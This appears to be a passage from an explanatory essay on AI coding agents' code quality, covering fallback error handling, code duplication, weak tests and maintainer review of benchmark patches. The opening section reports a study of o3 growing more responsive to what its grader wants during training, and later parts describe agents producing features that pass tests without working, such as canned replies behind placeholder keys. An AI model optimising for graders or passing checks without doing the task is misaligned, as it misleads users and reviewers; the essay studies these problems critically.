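In a related study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model's choices depend on what it believes its grader wants. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

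The researchers gave the model false beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents. One version of the model was trained on documents describing a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred the opposite. For the other version, the preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both versions the same programming tasks and compared their coding styles.

One of the three style choices was how to handle errors. The model could write code that catches exceptions and returns a fallback, or code that uses Python's `assert` or `raise` to stop as soon as a condition fails. The other two choices were whether to use single or double quotation marks and which of two ways to build a list.

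Højmark and colleagues measured the effect as a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Here R₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader likes it and users don't, and R₂ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. If R₁ were 80% and R₂ were 50%, the odds would be 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the gap would be ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. A positive gap means that the model uses the style more often when it believes that only the grader likes it than when it believes that only users do.

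The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early copies of o3 to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other. The result was clearest on short Python problems and on a task that tempted the model to break a promise, and mixed on two other sets of tasks.

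This makes the training explanation somewhat more plausible, because it shows a model's coding style becoming more sensitive to the grader as reinforcement learning went on. But the researchers chose styles with no right answer and taught the model both versions of each preference. A model that follows its grader would write fewer fallbacks if it believed the grader disliked them. The experiment leaves out the most important step, because it doesn't show what o3 believed about fallbacks beforehand or whether it wrote more of them as training continued. The main trend also averages the three style choices, so it provides little evidence about error handling in particular, and it comes from one training run of an older model.

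The simple version of the explanation also doesn't require the model to think about graders. A model could pick up the habit of writing fallbacks because it worked.

### Other explanations

Models may write so many fallbacks because they are copying people. Before any reinforcement learning, they learn from public code, including tutorials, where a broad exception handler is a convenient way to keep an example running. Badly handled exceptions were a familiar problem long before coding agents. *CatchAll* (2026), a paper on using AI to write better exception handling, lists earlier studies of such failures in large Java systems and in cloud services. If copying is the main cause, a model should write about as many needless fallbacks before reinforcement learning as after it. Researchers could test this directly by counting the fallbacks written by saved copies of a model from one training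 run, as Højmark and colleagues could do with o3.

Another possibility is that agents don't know which errors can happen. A programmer who has worked on a system for years knows that one service fails every week and another never does. An agent often writes its error handling before the code has ever run, so it tries to cover every possible error. ParanoiaEval's results suggest that this is at most part of the answer. Luo and colleagues had experts check that an agent would come across the decisive fact during the task, but the fact removed only about 9 of the 39 percentage points.

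Agents paid more attention to what the user told them. When the user's instructions limited a precaution, such as how many times to repeat a check, the rate of excess fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. When the instructions said the user had already accepted a risk, it fell from 54.0% to 19.3%. These tasks involved different precautions, so the comparison isn't exact. But the results are consistent with a model that has learned to follow instructions closely and to treat facts in the codebase as less binding. That would be a problem for teams that rely on the agent to work out which errors matter.

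Human taste may contribute too. Code full of checks looks careful, so a person or an AI model scoring answers during training could prefer it. *AppForge* presents GPT-5's extra safeguards as a sign of robustness. Some of them did make the code more robust, but a scorer who gives credit for safeguards in general will also reward useless ones. This would still be an effect of training, but better tests alone would not fix it.

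Goedecke also considers whether the companies ask for fallbacks in the hidden instructions they give their agents. Such instructions probably don't explain all the fallbacks, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 both ran inside Claude Code, yet one guarded against impossible failures almost four times as often as the other. Unless Claude Code gives the two models very different instructions, most of that gap must come from the models themselves.

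The same gap is hard to explain by reinforcement learning in general, since companies now use it on all their leading coding models. The details of the tests and rewards probably matter more. The training explanation is a good hypothesis with a clear mechanism, and the habit could easily start with copying. Nobody has yet shown how much each contributes.

### Too many checks, or too few?

A widely quoted study seems to show the opposite. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, analysed 470 open-source pull requests for *Our new report* (2025), 320 with signs of AI authorship and 150 without. It found an average of 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group, where code often lacked checks for missing values and thorough exception handling.

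*Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a sponsored article by CodeRabbit on Stack Overflow's blog, reports the opposite of what is evidently the same result, saying that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions". The two versions cannot both be right, because one means too few checks and the other means more.

The first version is much more likely to be correct. The study counted problems per hundred pull requests, so it would have counted missing checks, not checks that were present. The claim also appears in a list of things that AI code does badly, where praise for its error checking is out of place. The article also wrongly says that the company scanned 470 repositories, when the study covered 470 pull requests. Somebody probably misread a heading such as "error handling" while summarising the report.

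Even the first version is weak evidence about fallbacks. CodeRabbit could not confirm who wrote each pull request, so some of the "human" code may have come from AI tools. It counted issues per pull request without adjusting for length, and longer changes have room for more issues. It also used its own issue categories. A reviewer that looks for missing checks will find them, and may treat a needless fallback as a strength.

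Missing checks and needless fallbacks can occur together. An agent could write the `get_balance` function above, with its handler for every possible error, and then omit the check that a customer has enough money for a withdrawal. The handler would keep the program from crashing, while the missing check could let customers withdraw more than they have. A test that only looks for crashes would catch neither mistake. CodeRabbit advises teams to prompt their agents for guardrails "where needed". If a team leaves out "where needed", the agent may add more broad handlers and still omit the withdrawal check.

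A count of broad exception handlers in comparable agent and human code would be more useful. Static analysis can find these handlers automatically, and some teams already forbid them. The large studies of agent code come close to such a count. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) checked 302,600 commits by AI tools with several analysers, including Pylint, which has a rule against catching every exception. It found 484,366 issues, but 89.3% of them were classed as "code smells", or signs of poor design, and that total does not show how many were broad handlers.

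*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used the analysis tool SonarQube to check 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents, and ranked the rules that the new code broke most often. The most common violation, with 212 cases, was repeating the same piece of text in several places. None of the top three rules for any type of issue concerned exceptions, though broad exception handlers might still be common further down the ranking. The study has no human code for comparison.

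## Do coding agents duplicate code that already exists?

The repeated text that Cynthia and colleagues found in agents' bug fixes is easy to detect automatically. Duplication is harder to detect when an agent writes a new version of an existing function without copying it. Programmers call code that repeats other code a "code clone" and sort clones into four types by how closely the text matches.

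### Four types of clone

Suppose an online shop's codebase has this function, which adds 20% sales tax to a price:

```python
def add_tax(price):
    tax = price * 0.20
    return price + tax
```

The definitions below follow *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which takes them from earlier work by Roy and colleagues. A Type-1 clone is an exact copy, apart from spacing, layout and comments:

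```python
def add_tax(price):
    # Sales tax is 20%
    tax = price * 0.20
    return price + tax
```

A Type-2 clone has the same structure but different names or values:

```python
def invoice_total(amount):
    vat = amount * 0.20
    return amount + vat
```

In a Type-3 clone, somebody has also added, removed or changed some lines:

```python
def invoice_total(amount):
    vat = amount * 0.20
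    vat = round(vat, 2)
    return amount + vat
```

A Type-4 clone does the same job with different code:

```python
def renewal_charge(fee):
    return fee * 1.2
```

A text-matching tool splits code into names, numbers and symbols, then looks for long sequences that appear more than once. This catches exact copies. It can also catch renamed copies if the tool treats all names as equal, and edited copies if it allows gaps in a sequence. But `renewal_charge` has almost no text in common with `add_tax`, and a tool loose enough to match them would also match thousands of unrelated functions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) gives this as the reason traditional detectors, which flag any pair above a set level of similarity, struggle with Type-4 clones. AI-written code may make detection harder. In *Are Classical Clone Detectors Good Enough For the AI Era?*, Alam,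 Roy and colleagues (2025) note that researchers validated these detectors mainly on human-written code, and that AI-generated clones have patterns of their own.

### One tax rule in three places

Suppose the shop uses `add_tax` at the checkout, `invoice_total` for business customers and `renewal_charge` for monthly subscriptions. The tax rate rises from 20% to 22%. A programmer searches the codebase for `0.20`, corrects the two functions that contain it and runs the tests. The search misses `renewal_charge`, which contains `1.2`. The test for `renewal_charge` expects a £50 subscription to cost £60 with tax, and still passes because the code and the test both use the old rate.

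The correct charge is now £61. With 3,000 subscribers, the shop collects £3,000 too little every month, and nobody may notice until an accountant compares the tax collected with the tax owed. If `invoice_total` and `renewal_charge` had both called `add_tax`, the programmer would have needed to change only one number. The subscription test would also have provided a useful warning by failing until somebody updated the expected price.

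Some duplication is sensible. The standard rate of sales tax is 20% in both Britain and France, but software for a shop that sells in both countries should have a separate rule for each, because either government could change its rate. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Kapser and Godfrey that documents good engineering reasons for duplicating code. A count of duplicates therefore includes some that a careful programmer would have written on purpose.

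### Why agents rewrite what they could reuse

A programmer who has worked on the shop's code for years remembers that `add_tax` exists. An agent usually starts a task without that knowledge and can read only part of a large codebase while it works, so it has to search for existing functions, often by guessing their names. If it doesn't search, or the search fails, it can write a new version in seconds, and the tests will pass.

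In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes agents duplicating existing code in CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a team's automatic builds have succeeded. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, and Doernenburg asked agents to add support for GitLab, a similar site. The generated code worked, but it repeated the logic for constructing web addresses in several places instead of using the existing functions. The copies were often incomplete, and some lacked an option that let programmers substitute a different address during testing.

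Doernenburg calls this an anecdote. He had asked the agent to write GitLab equivalents of three GitHub files, so he was asking for some similarity, but not for repeated address code. An incomplete copy is also worse than an exact one because it differs from the original from the start.

Coding agents can also duplicate code from outside the project. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a patch in which a model copied code from a library, a package of code that other people maintain, instead of calling the library. The copied code would not receive any security fixes that the maintainers later made to the library.

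Ma, Wang and colleagues tested the causes more systematically in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026). They built 75 series of five programming tasks on top of established Python libraries. In each task, a good solution would call functions already in the library. From the second task on, it would also call functions the agent had written earlier. The agent started every task with no memory of the last one, but its earlier code stayed in the codebase, and the instructions listed the functions it had written and encouraged it to reuse them. Ma and colleagues ran four models in two agent programs, for 3,000 attempts in total.

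Agents read 83.6% of the library functions they needed on the first task, but only 35.4% by the fifth. This supports the idea that agents duplicate code because they haven't found the original, but it can't be the whole explanation. Agents opened nearly all of their own earlier functions every time, yet the share they reused fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth.

Ma and colleagues counted a function as rewritten if the agent did not call it but did call at least 80% of the functions the original relied on. The share of series containing a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. The count is cumulative, so it would rise even if agents duplicated code at a constant rate. If they rewrote something in 13.8% of series at every step, independently, the share after five tasks would be 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52%. Duplicates therefore accumulated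 at a roughly steady rate. The evidence that agents got worse over time is the fall in reading and reuse.

A further experiment with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, varied what the instructions included about its earlier work. The model reused 67.8% of the functions it should have when given a list of its earlier functions, compared with 30.0% without the list. When the instructions contained the complete code of those functions instead, it reused 29.2%, and by the fifth task 94.7% of the series contained a rewritten function. A short list seems to help more than the full code, but only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain much of the difference.

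Pass rates barely changed as the duplicates accumulated. If training mainly rewards passing tests, as in the proposed explanation for fallbacks, an agent that rewrites `add_tax` correctly gets the same reward as one that calls it. Yet the models that reused more code also tended to solve more tasks. In the agent program OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused 75.7% of the library functions and fully solved 72.3% of the tasks, while Qwen3.7-plus reused 50.5% and solved 30.4%. Rewarding success might therefore encourage some reuse indirectly, because an existing function may already handle cases that a new version would get wrong. The study shows that agents often fail to reuse code, but it did not compare them with human programmers, so it doesn't show whether they do this more often than people.

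### The redundancy score

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, did compare agents with people, using a measure designed to catch Type-4 clones. They used an AI model to convert each function into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that functions with similar meanings should get similar lists. They then compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

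Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| is the length of the arrow you get by treating the list u as an arrow in space. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for two arrows that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

For each pull request, Huang and colleagues first used a tool called PyRef to exclude functions that the change had only moved or renamed. They then embedded the remaining new functions and every function already in the codebase, and matched each new function with the existing function most similar to it. The highest of these similarities is the pull request's Max Redundancy Score. If a change adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.35 and 0.9, its score is 0.9. They chose the maximum because one bad duplicate can cause trouble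 later, however original the rest of the change is.

They applied this to 617 pull requests in crewAI, an open-source Python framework for building AI agents. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a ratio of 1.87, and the difference was statistically significant. The two groups looked similar at low scores, and most of the gap came from scores between 0.3 and 0.8.

An average score of 0.287, for example, means that the closest match was, on average, fairly weak, not that 28.7% of the code was duplicated. The paper doesn't explain how it scored pull requests that added no functions. If it counted them as 0, agents could have a higher average partly because they added new functions more often. A pull request with many new functions also has more chances to include one that closely matches existing code.

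Embedding similarity is an imperfect sign of duplication. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) tested three embedding models on AI-written descriptions of functions, counting a similarity above 0.8 as a clone. One model found 93% of the real clones but also flagged every pair that was not a clone. Another correctly rejected 84% of the non-clones but found only 31% of the real clones. Huang and colleagues used a different model and compared the code directly, so these error rates don't carry over to their results, but they checked only ten of those results by hand.

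The biggest limit of the redundancy result is that it comes from a single project, crewAI. Huang and colleagues used only one project because the calculation took a lot of computing, and they chose crewAI because it had the most pull requests in their data. The result is good evidence that agents there wrote more code resembling what already existed, but it doesn't show how common this is elsewhere.

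The study also doesn't show that agents write longer changes. In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents added an average of 23.8 lines of code and people added 23.0. The clearest difference was in deletions, where people removed an average of 26.3 lines of multi-line text (often documentation in Python) and agents removed 8.5.

Huang and colleagues also examined reviewers' reactions across this larger set. They excluded comments by bots and used a language model to sort the rest by emotion. Most comments were neutral, whether the pull request came from an agent or a person. Agents' pull requests drew larger shares of neutral, joyful and sad comments than people's did, and smaller shares of comments expressing anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Reviewers were therefore no more negative about agents' code overall, even though it had scored worse for redundancy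 in crewAI.

The paper takes this as a sign that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so duplicates build up unnoticed. That could be true, but tone is a poor measure of vigilance. A reviewer can calmly ask for a duplicate to be removed, and Chen and Stratton found that requests for changes became more common after firms adopted agents. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry at a machine. Counting how often reviewers mentioned duplication in the highest-scoring pull requests would test the claim more directly.

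### Studies that disagree

The largest direct comparison found less duplication in AI-written code than in human-written code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified AI-written code by searching GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT". They compared 7,471 AI-written files with 15,424 files from the same projects that predated any visible AI use. A text-matching tool called jscpd flagged 27.57% of lines in the human files as duplicates, and 14.29% in the AI files. Nearly all of the difference was in duplication between files.

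Mao and colleagues often matched two human files to one AI file, which could have made the human files look more repetitive. But when they used only one match, the human code still had more duplication between files. The main weakness is that jscpd, the tool they used to detect duplication, would find human copies and miss AI ones if people copy and paste while AI models write the same logic afresh. The result therefore can't show whether AI tools duplicate less or duplicate in ways that jscpd misses. People who label their AI-written code may also be more careful than those who don't, and many of the labelled files came from chat tools, not agents.

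Marchezan and colleagues looked for Type-4 similarity, meaning code that does the same thing but is written differently, in 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python. They compared versions from 2021, 2024 and 2026. By the 2026 version, coding agents had left traces in every project. Similarity fell in the Java projects compared with 2021 and did not change significantly in the Python ones. Overall code quality was stable or slightly better.

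The study by Marchezan and colleagues is useful evidence against a dramatic rise in duplication, but its 2021 comparison has a problem. The 2021 group had about 20,000 functions per project, while the later groups, which included only newly added functions, had about 2,000. The study compared each function with its nearest matches, and a function is more likely to have a close match in a larger group. The later groups were similar in size, and between them the median similarity across all pairs rose in both languages, from 0.290 to 0.392 in Python by one measure. But those medians give more weight to large projects, and the study found no consistent increase when every project counted equally. It also seems to compare new functions mainly with each other, so it could miss a new function that repeats an old one.

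Smaller tests tend to find more duplication with AI. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), 9 of the 39 solutions by developers using AI assistants introduced new duplication, compared with 4 of the 37 by developers without them. With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs and found that redundant code accumulated faster than it had in a sample of real Python projects. The agents made every design decision alone, while people maintained the real projects.

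Writing for HackerNoon, akucherenko scanned 49 vibe-coded GitHub projects with the tool jscpd and found average duplication of 7.98%, above what the article describes as an industry benchmark of 3–5%. That result is easy to misread because the scan included no human-written projects for comparison. Mao and colleagues used the same tool and found far higher rates in both human-written and AI-written code, so the percentages clearly depend on which files a researcher scans and how. The highest rates in akucherenko's scan, 30–40%, were in libraries of instructions for coding agents, and mostly came from text and page templates repeated for different agent platforms. Some of that repetition may be deliberate, since each platform needs its own copy.

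### GitClear's trends

The most widely quoted figures on duplication come from GitClear, which sells software that measures code changes for engineering teams. It has a commercial interest in managers worrying about code quality. GitClear states on the download form for its *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) that it will use readers' contact details to tell them about its products. But it also has far more data than most researchers.

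GitClear's 2025 report covered 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024, before coding agents were common. According to LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), blocks of at least five lines that duplicated nearby code became eight times as frequent during 2024. GitClear advertises a fourfold rise in cloning on its website, so the size of the increase evidently depends on the measure.

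The report also found that copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. A moved line is one that a programmer takes from one place and puts in another, often to turn repeated code into a shared function. *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, from GitClear, says moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. The 2025 figures may be partly forecasts, because the report's data ended in 2024 and it included projections for 2025.

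LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives figures from a newer study by GitClear and GitKraken, another maker of programming tools. The study covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026.

| Measure in the 2026 study | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | up 81% |
| Moved code | down 70% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | down 35% |
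| Changes to code untouched for over a year | down 74% |
| Code that suppresses errors | up 47% |

The fall in function calls is the most direct sign of less reuse. Moved code is a weaker sign, because a programmer who calls an existing function doesn't move anything. The rise in error suppression fits the earlier complaints about fallbacks. This measure is closer to a count of exception handlers than those in the studies of agent code, but it also includes other ways of ignoring unexpected values, and some of those will have been sensible choices.

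Duplication now seems to be levelling off. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that it had increased less in the latest data, which he found encouraging.

These are trends over time, so the effect of AI can't be separated from the effects of other changes. Over the same years, firms started different kinds of projects and reorganised their teams, and GitClear's mix of customers may have shifted. The study also found that only a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. If the other three quarters had stayed at the original level of duplication and all commits were the same size, the AI-assisted quarter would need 4.2 times the original level to produce an 81% rise overall. That is possible, but the rise could also come from unlabelled AI use or from more duplication by people working without AI.

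Comparing heavy AI users with other programmers wouldn't settle the question either. In a January 2026 study, GitClear found that heavy users produced four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users, but warned that the gap partly reflected which programmers chose to use AI most. Chen and Stratton's method of comparing early and late adopters would give more convincing evidence if someone applied it to duplication.

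### Can an agent update every copy?

Duplication would matter less if an agent could reliably find and correct all the copies. An agent given the new tax rate might search the whole codebase, recognise `fee * 1.2` as a tax calculation, and fix all three functions within minutes. Duplicates have caused problems largely because people forget where they are, and an agent can keep searching after a person would get bored.

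In the closest study to this question, *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025), four coding agents tried to fix 404 bugs that each needed coordinated edits in several places. Claude Code's changes passed all the tests for 92.8% of the bugs, and Qwen Code's did for 27.0%. The agents succeeded less often when the necessary edits were more varied and more widely scattered.

Claude Code's result is impressive for a tool from 2025, but it didn't always change every file that the original repair had changed. Even the best of the four agents in the study changed them all for only 75.3% of the bugs, so for at least 17.5% of the bugs, Claude Code passed the tests while leaving one or more of those files unchanged. Some of these will be valid repairs made elsewhere. In others, the agent may have missed a place that the tests didn't check, as with the subscription charge.

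Correcting duplicates is easier in one way than fixing the bugs in the study, because the edits tend to be alike. But each of those bugs came with failing tests to show that something was wrong, and a forgotten copy often has none, so the agent must find it by searching. Ma and colleagues found that agents read less and less of the relevant code as a project went on. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* includes a similar failure by Claude, which fixed the code that saved a table but left out the matching code to load it again.

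So the reply is partly right. Current agents can probably update exact and renamed copies fairly reliably, which makes those copies less of a problem than they used to be. Type-4 clones remain a risk because the agent has to recognise that two different-looking functions follow the same rule, and that they are meant to. For example, it must not change the French tax rate because the British one has risen. A reviewer has to read every edit and consider whether the agent missed a copy. An agent that can find all the copies would usually do better to replace them with calls to one function, so that the next change needs only one edit.

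## How can a feature that does not work pass its tests?

A feature can fail for every customer and still pass all its tests, because a test shows only that some code gave the expected result for one input, under conditions the test set up. The code may fail with other inputs or once it is connected to the rest of the program, and the expected result may have been wrong.

### An empty file

An accounting app needs a button that lets customers download their invoices as a spreadsheet. A coding agent writes this function to create the file:

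```python
def export_invoices(user, path):
    rows = database.invoices_for(user.id)
    with open(path, "w") as file:
        for row in rows:
            file.write(f"{row.client},{row.total}\n")
    return "Export complete"
```

The database stores invoices under customer numbers, which start at 10,000, but `user.id` is a login number such as 7. No customer has the number 7, so the database returns an empty list. Nothing raises an exception, so the function writes an empty file and reports success.

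The agent also writes a test:

```python
def test_message():
    assert export_invoices(test_user, "out.csv") == "Export complete"
```

This passes, because the function returns the same message whether or not the file has anything in it. A more careful test would open the file:

```python
def test_file():
    database.invoices_for = lambda number: [Invoice("Acme", 120)]
    export_invoices(test_user, "out.csv")
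    assert open("out.csv").read() == "Acme,120\n"
```

This test passes too. Its first line replaces the database lookup with a mock, a stand-in that imitates another part of the program during a test. The mock returns an invoice for Acme whatever number it receives, so it hides the one step that fails. Programmers have good reasons to use mocks, which are fast, give the same answer every time, and let them test a checkout without charging a real card. But a test that uses a mock is reliable only to the extent that the mock behaves like the part it replaces.

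Using a real database might not help either. If an agent has wrongly written the export to look up invoices by login number, it will also save the test's sample invoice under `test_user.id`, where the export will find it. The test passes because it repeats the code's mistake. Programmers who test their own work can also repeat their mistakes, but a colleague who reads the test might notice.

Even if somebody corrects the number, the tests still cover only clients with simple names. An invoice for "Smith, Jones & Co" puts an extra comma in the file, so the spreadsheet shows the total in the wrong column.

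The button could also fail to export anything even if the function works correctly. An agent might build the screen first, with a button that only displays "Export complete", and never connect it to `export_invoices`. Tests of the function would pass, and so would a test that clicks the button and looks for the message. Or the agent might fill the file with three invented invoices while it works on the layout, then leave them in. Customers would probably take longer to notice plausible fake invoices than an empty file.

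An end-to-end test, which uses the app as a customer would, could catch most of these faults. It would create an invoice through the app's form, click the button and open the file. These tests are slow and often break for unrelated reasons, such as a redesigned page, so teams tend to write few of them. This one would also miss the comma unless somebody thought to include it.

### Applications that look finished

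DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, found several of these faults in practice. In a January 2026 report, its researchers describe vibe coding more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. They recorded every failure they encountered and sorted hundreds of them into nine patterns.

| Pattern | DAPLab's example |
|---|---|
| Layout does not match the request | A calendar shows its days in one vertical line |
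| App loses track of its current state | A task dragged down a list lands in the wrong place |
| Wrong business rules | A discount applies to single items instead of the whole order |
| Mismanaged data | The agent looks up a ticket with the wrong kind of ID |
| Failed connections to outside services | A made-up access key leads to a canned reply |
| Security holes | Ordinary users receive answers from private code |
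| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same setup |
| Poor awareness of the codebase | The agent rewrites an algorithm that a library provides |
| Hidden errors | The screen stays on "Generating…" after a failure |

The failed connections are the clearest case of a feature that looks finished but does not work. In a journal app, a button was supposed to summarise the user's entry with an AI model. The agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so every request failed and the app showed a stock sentence about having had a good day. A test that checked only for some text under the button would have passed.

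Wrong business rules can be just as hard to see. The app was supposed to take 10% off orders over $40, but the agent could instead take 10% off each item that cost more than $40. For a basket with a $50 item and a $20 item, the correct total is $63, but the agent's version charges $65. If the only test uses a single $50 item, it passes under either rule because both give $45. Hidden errors and security holes can also go unnoticed, since the program keeps running and the person who asked for it may see nothing wrong.

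DAPLab concludes that agents put running code ahead of correct code. This fits the training explanation for fallbacks, but the study did not test that explanation. The report also draws too sharp a contrast between the visible crashes of traditional software and the silent bugs of vibe coding. Some vibe-coding bugs are easy to see, such as a calendar displayed in a single column, and human programmers have always written silent bugs too. The study is good evidence that these failures happen but poor evidence of how often, because it doesn't give the number of failures in each pattern. It also doesn't compare its applications with ones that people wrote, and the tools date from November 2025.

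### How good are the tests that agents write?

The usual measure of testing is coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. In the export example, `test_message` runs four of the five lines inside the function, all but the one that writes an invoice. With its mock, `test_file` runs all five, so coverage is 100% even though the feature fails for everybody.

Low coverage is still a useful warning, because a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs. Dipongkor and colleagues found that projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Agents often added tests, but these raised coverage in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that included them and 22.5% of the Python ones.

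Some of the other tests may have been worthwhile, since a new test can check a line more strictly than an old one did. But in Python, at least, plenty of untested code was left to cover. Milanese et al. (2026) point out in *Testing with Coding Agents* that a pull request may also change unrelated code and tests. A reviewer who sees that an agent has added tests therefore knows very little until reading them.

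Agents also use more mocks than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Agents' commits changed tests more often than other commits did (23% against 13%). Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. The gap was a little smaller, 36% against 28%, in projects where agents were more active.

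Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching for names that contained words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". This method counts mocks but doesn't show whether any were excessive or hid a fault, and agents may add more because their commits are larger. It is more telling that people also widely used fakes, simplified but working versions of the real part, while agents relied mainly on mocks in the narrow sense. A fake database that filed invoices by customer number would have exposed the export bug, because it would have returned nothing for number 7.

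Mutation testing measures more directly how well the tests catch faults. A tool plants a small fault in the code, such as `<=` in place of `<`, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has "killed" the fault, and the tests are scored by the share of faults they kill. `test_message` would still pass if the tool deleted the line that writes each invoice, because it doesn't check that the invoice was written. `test_file` would kill that fault, but it would still pass if the tool replaced `user.id` with 0, because it doesn't check the number.

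Agents do well by this measure. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) examined tests from a codebase called Extractor and from the widely used Python projects Django and pandas, and concluded that Claude's tests were no weaker than people's. AI reviewers also graded the tests' design on seven scales. People checked the worst cases and found critical flaws in only 12 tests across the three codebases. These results count against the idea that agents write unusually bad tests, at least for one company's models.

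Mutation testing, though, takes the existing code as the standard and measures only whether the tests fail when that code changes. A test that expects the two-item basket to cost $65 will fail when the mutation tool changes the discount from 10% to 20%, so it counts as a good test even though it enforces the wrong rule. An agent's tests could be as good as a person's at catching later damage and still pass with a feature that never did what the customer asked.

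A simpler check is to run the agent's tests on the old code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses this check, from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. If an agent claims to have fixed a bug, its new tests must fail on the unfixed code. Both export tests would pass on the unfixed code, so they would not count as proof that the bug was gone. The check is much weaker for new features, because any test of `export_invoices` fails on a codebase that has no such function.

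### Would a maintainer merge it?

Many published figures for coding ability come from benchmarks graded by tests. SWE-bench Verified, long the best known, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent counts as solving one if its patch passes a set of tests. METR has checked how often such patches would satisfy the maintainers, who decide what goes into a project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reported a small first attempt, with 18 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, with a margin of error of 19 points, and METR's own staff reviewed the code for problems such as missing documentation.

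The newer comparison, from March 2026, is much stronger. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-generated patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

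That 68% shows how much maintainers' judgements vary, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than on this adjusted measure. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

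The difference looks even larger when METR converts the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to solve a problem that the model has an even chance of solving. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when the tests were used to judge its solutions and about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged them. Both estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's problems take long.

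Maintainers could reject a passing patch because it did not solve the problem, because it damaged other code, or because it was badly written. A badly written patch may still work, so the result does not mean that half of all passing patches were broken. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches than 3.5 Sonnet that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was poor quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that.

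The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally can, but METR also helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The gap varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so another set of projects could give a quite different average.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tests are flawed and that its solutions have leaked into models' training data. A model that had seen the human solution could be more likely both to pass the tests and to satisfy the maintainers, so it is hard to tell how the leak affected the gap METR found. In a separate analysis, OpenAI explains that tests written for one particular change may also reject other valid solutions. METR found this for only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, so overly strict tests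 probably had little effect on the comparison.

### Newer models and harder standards

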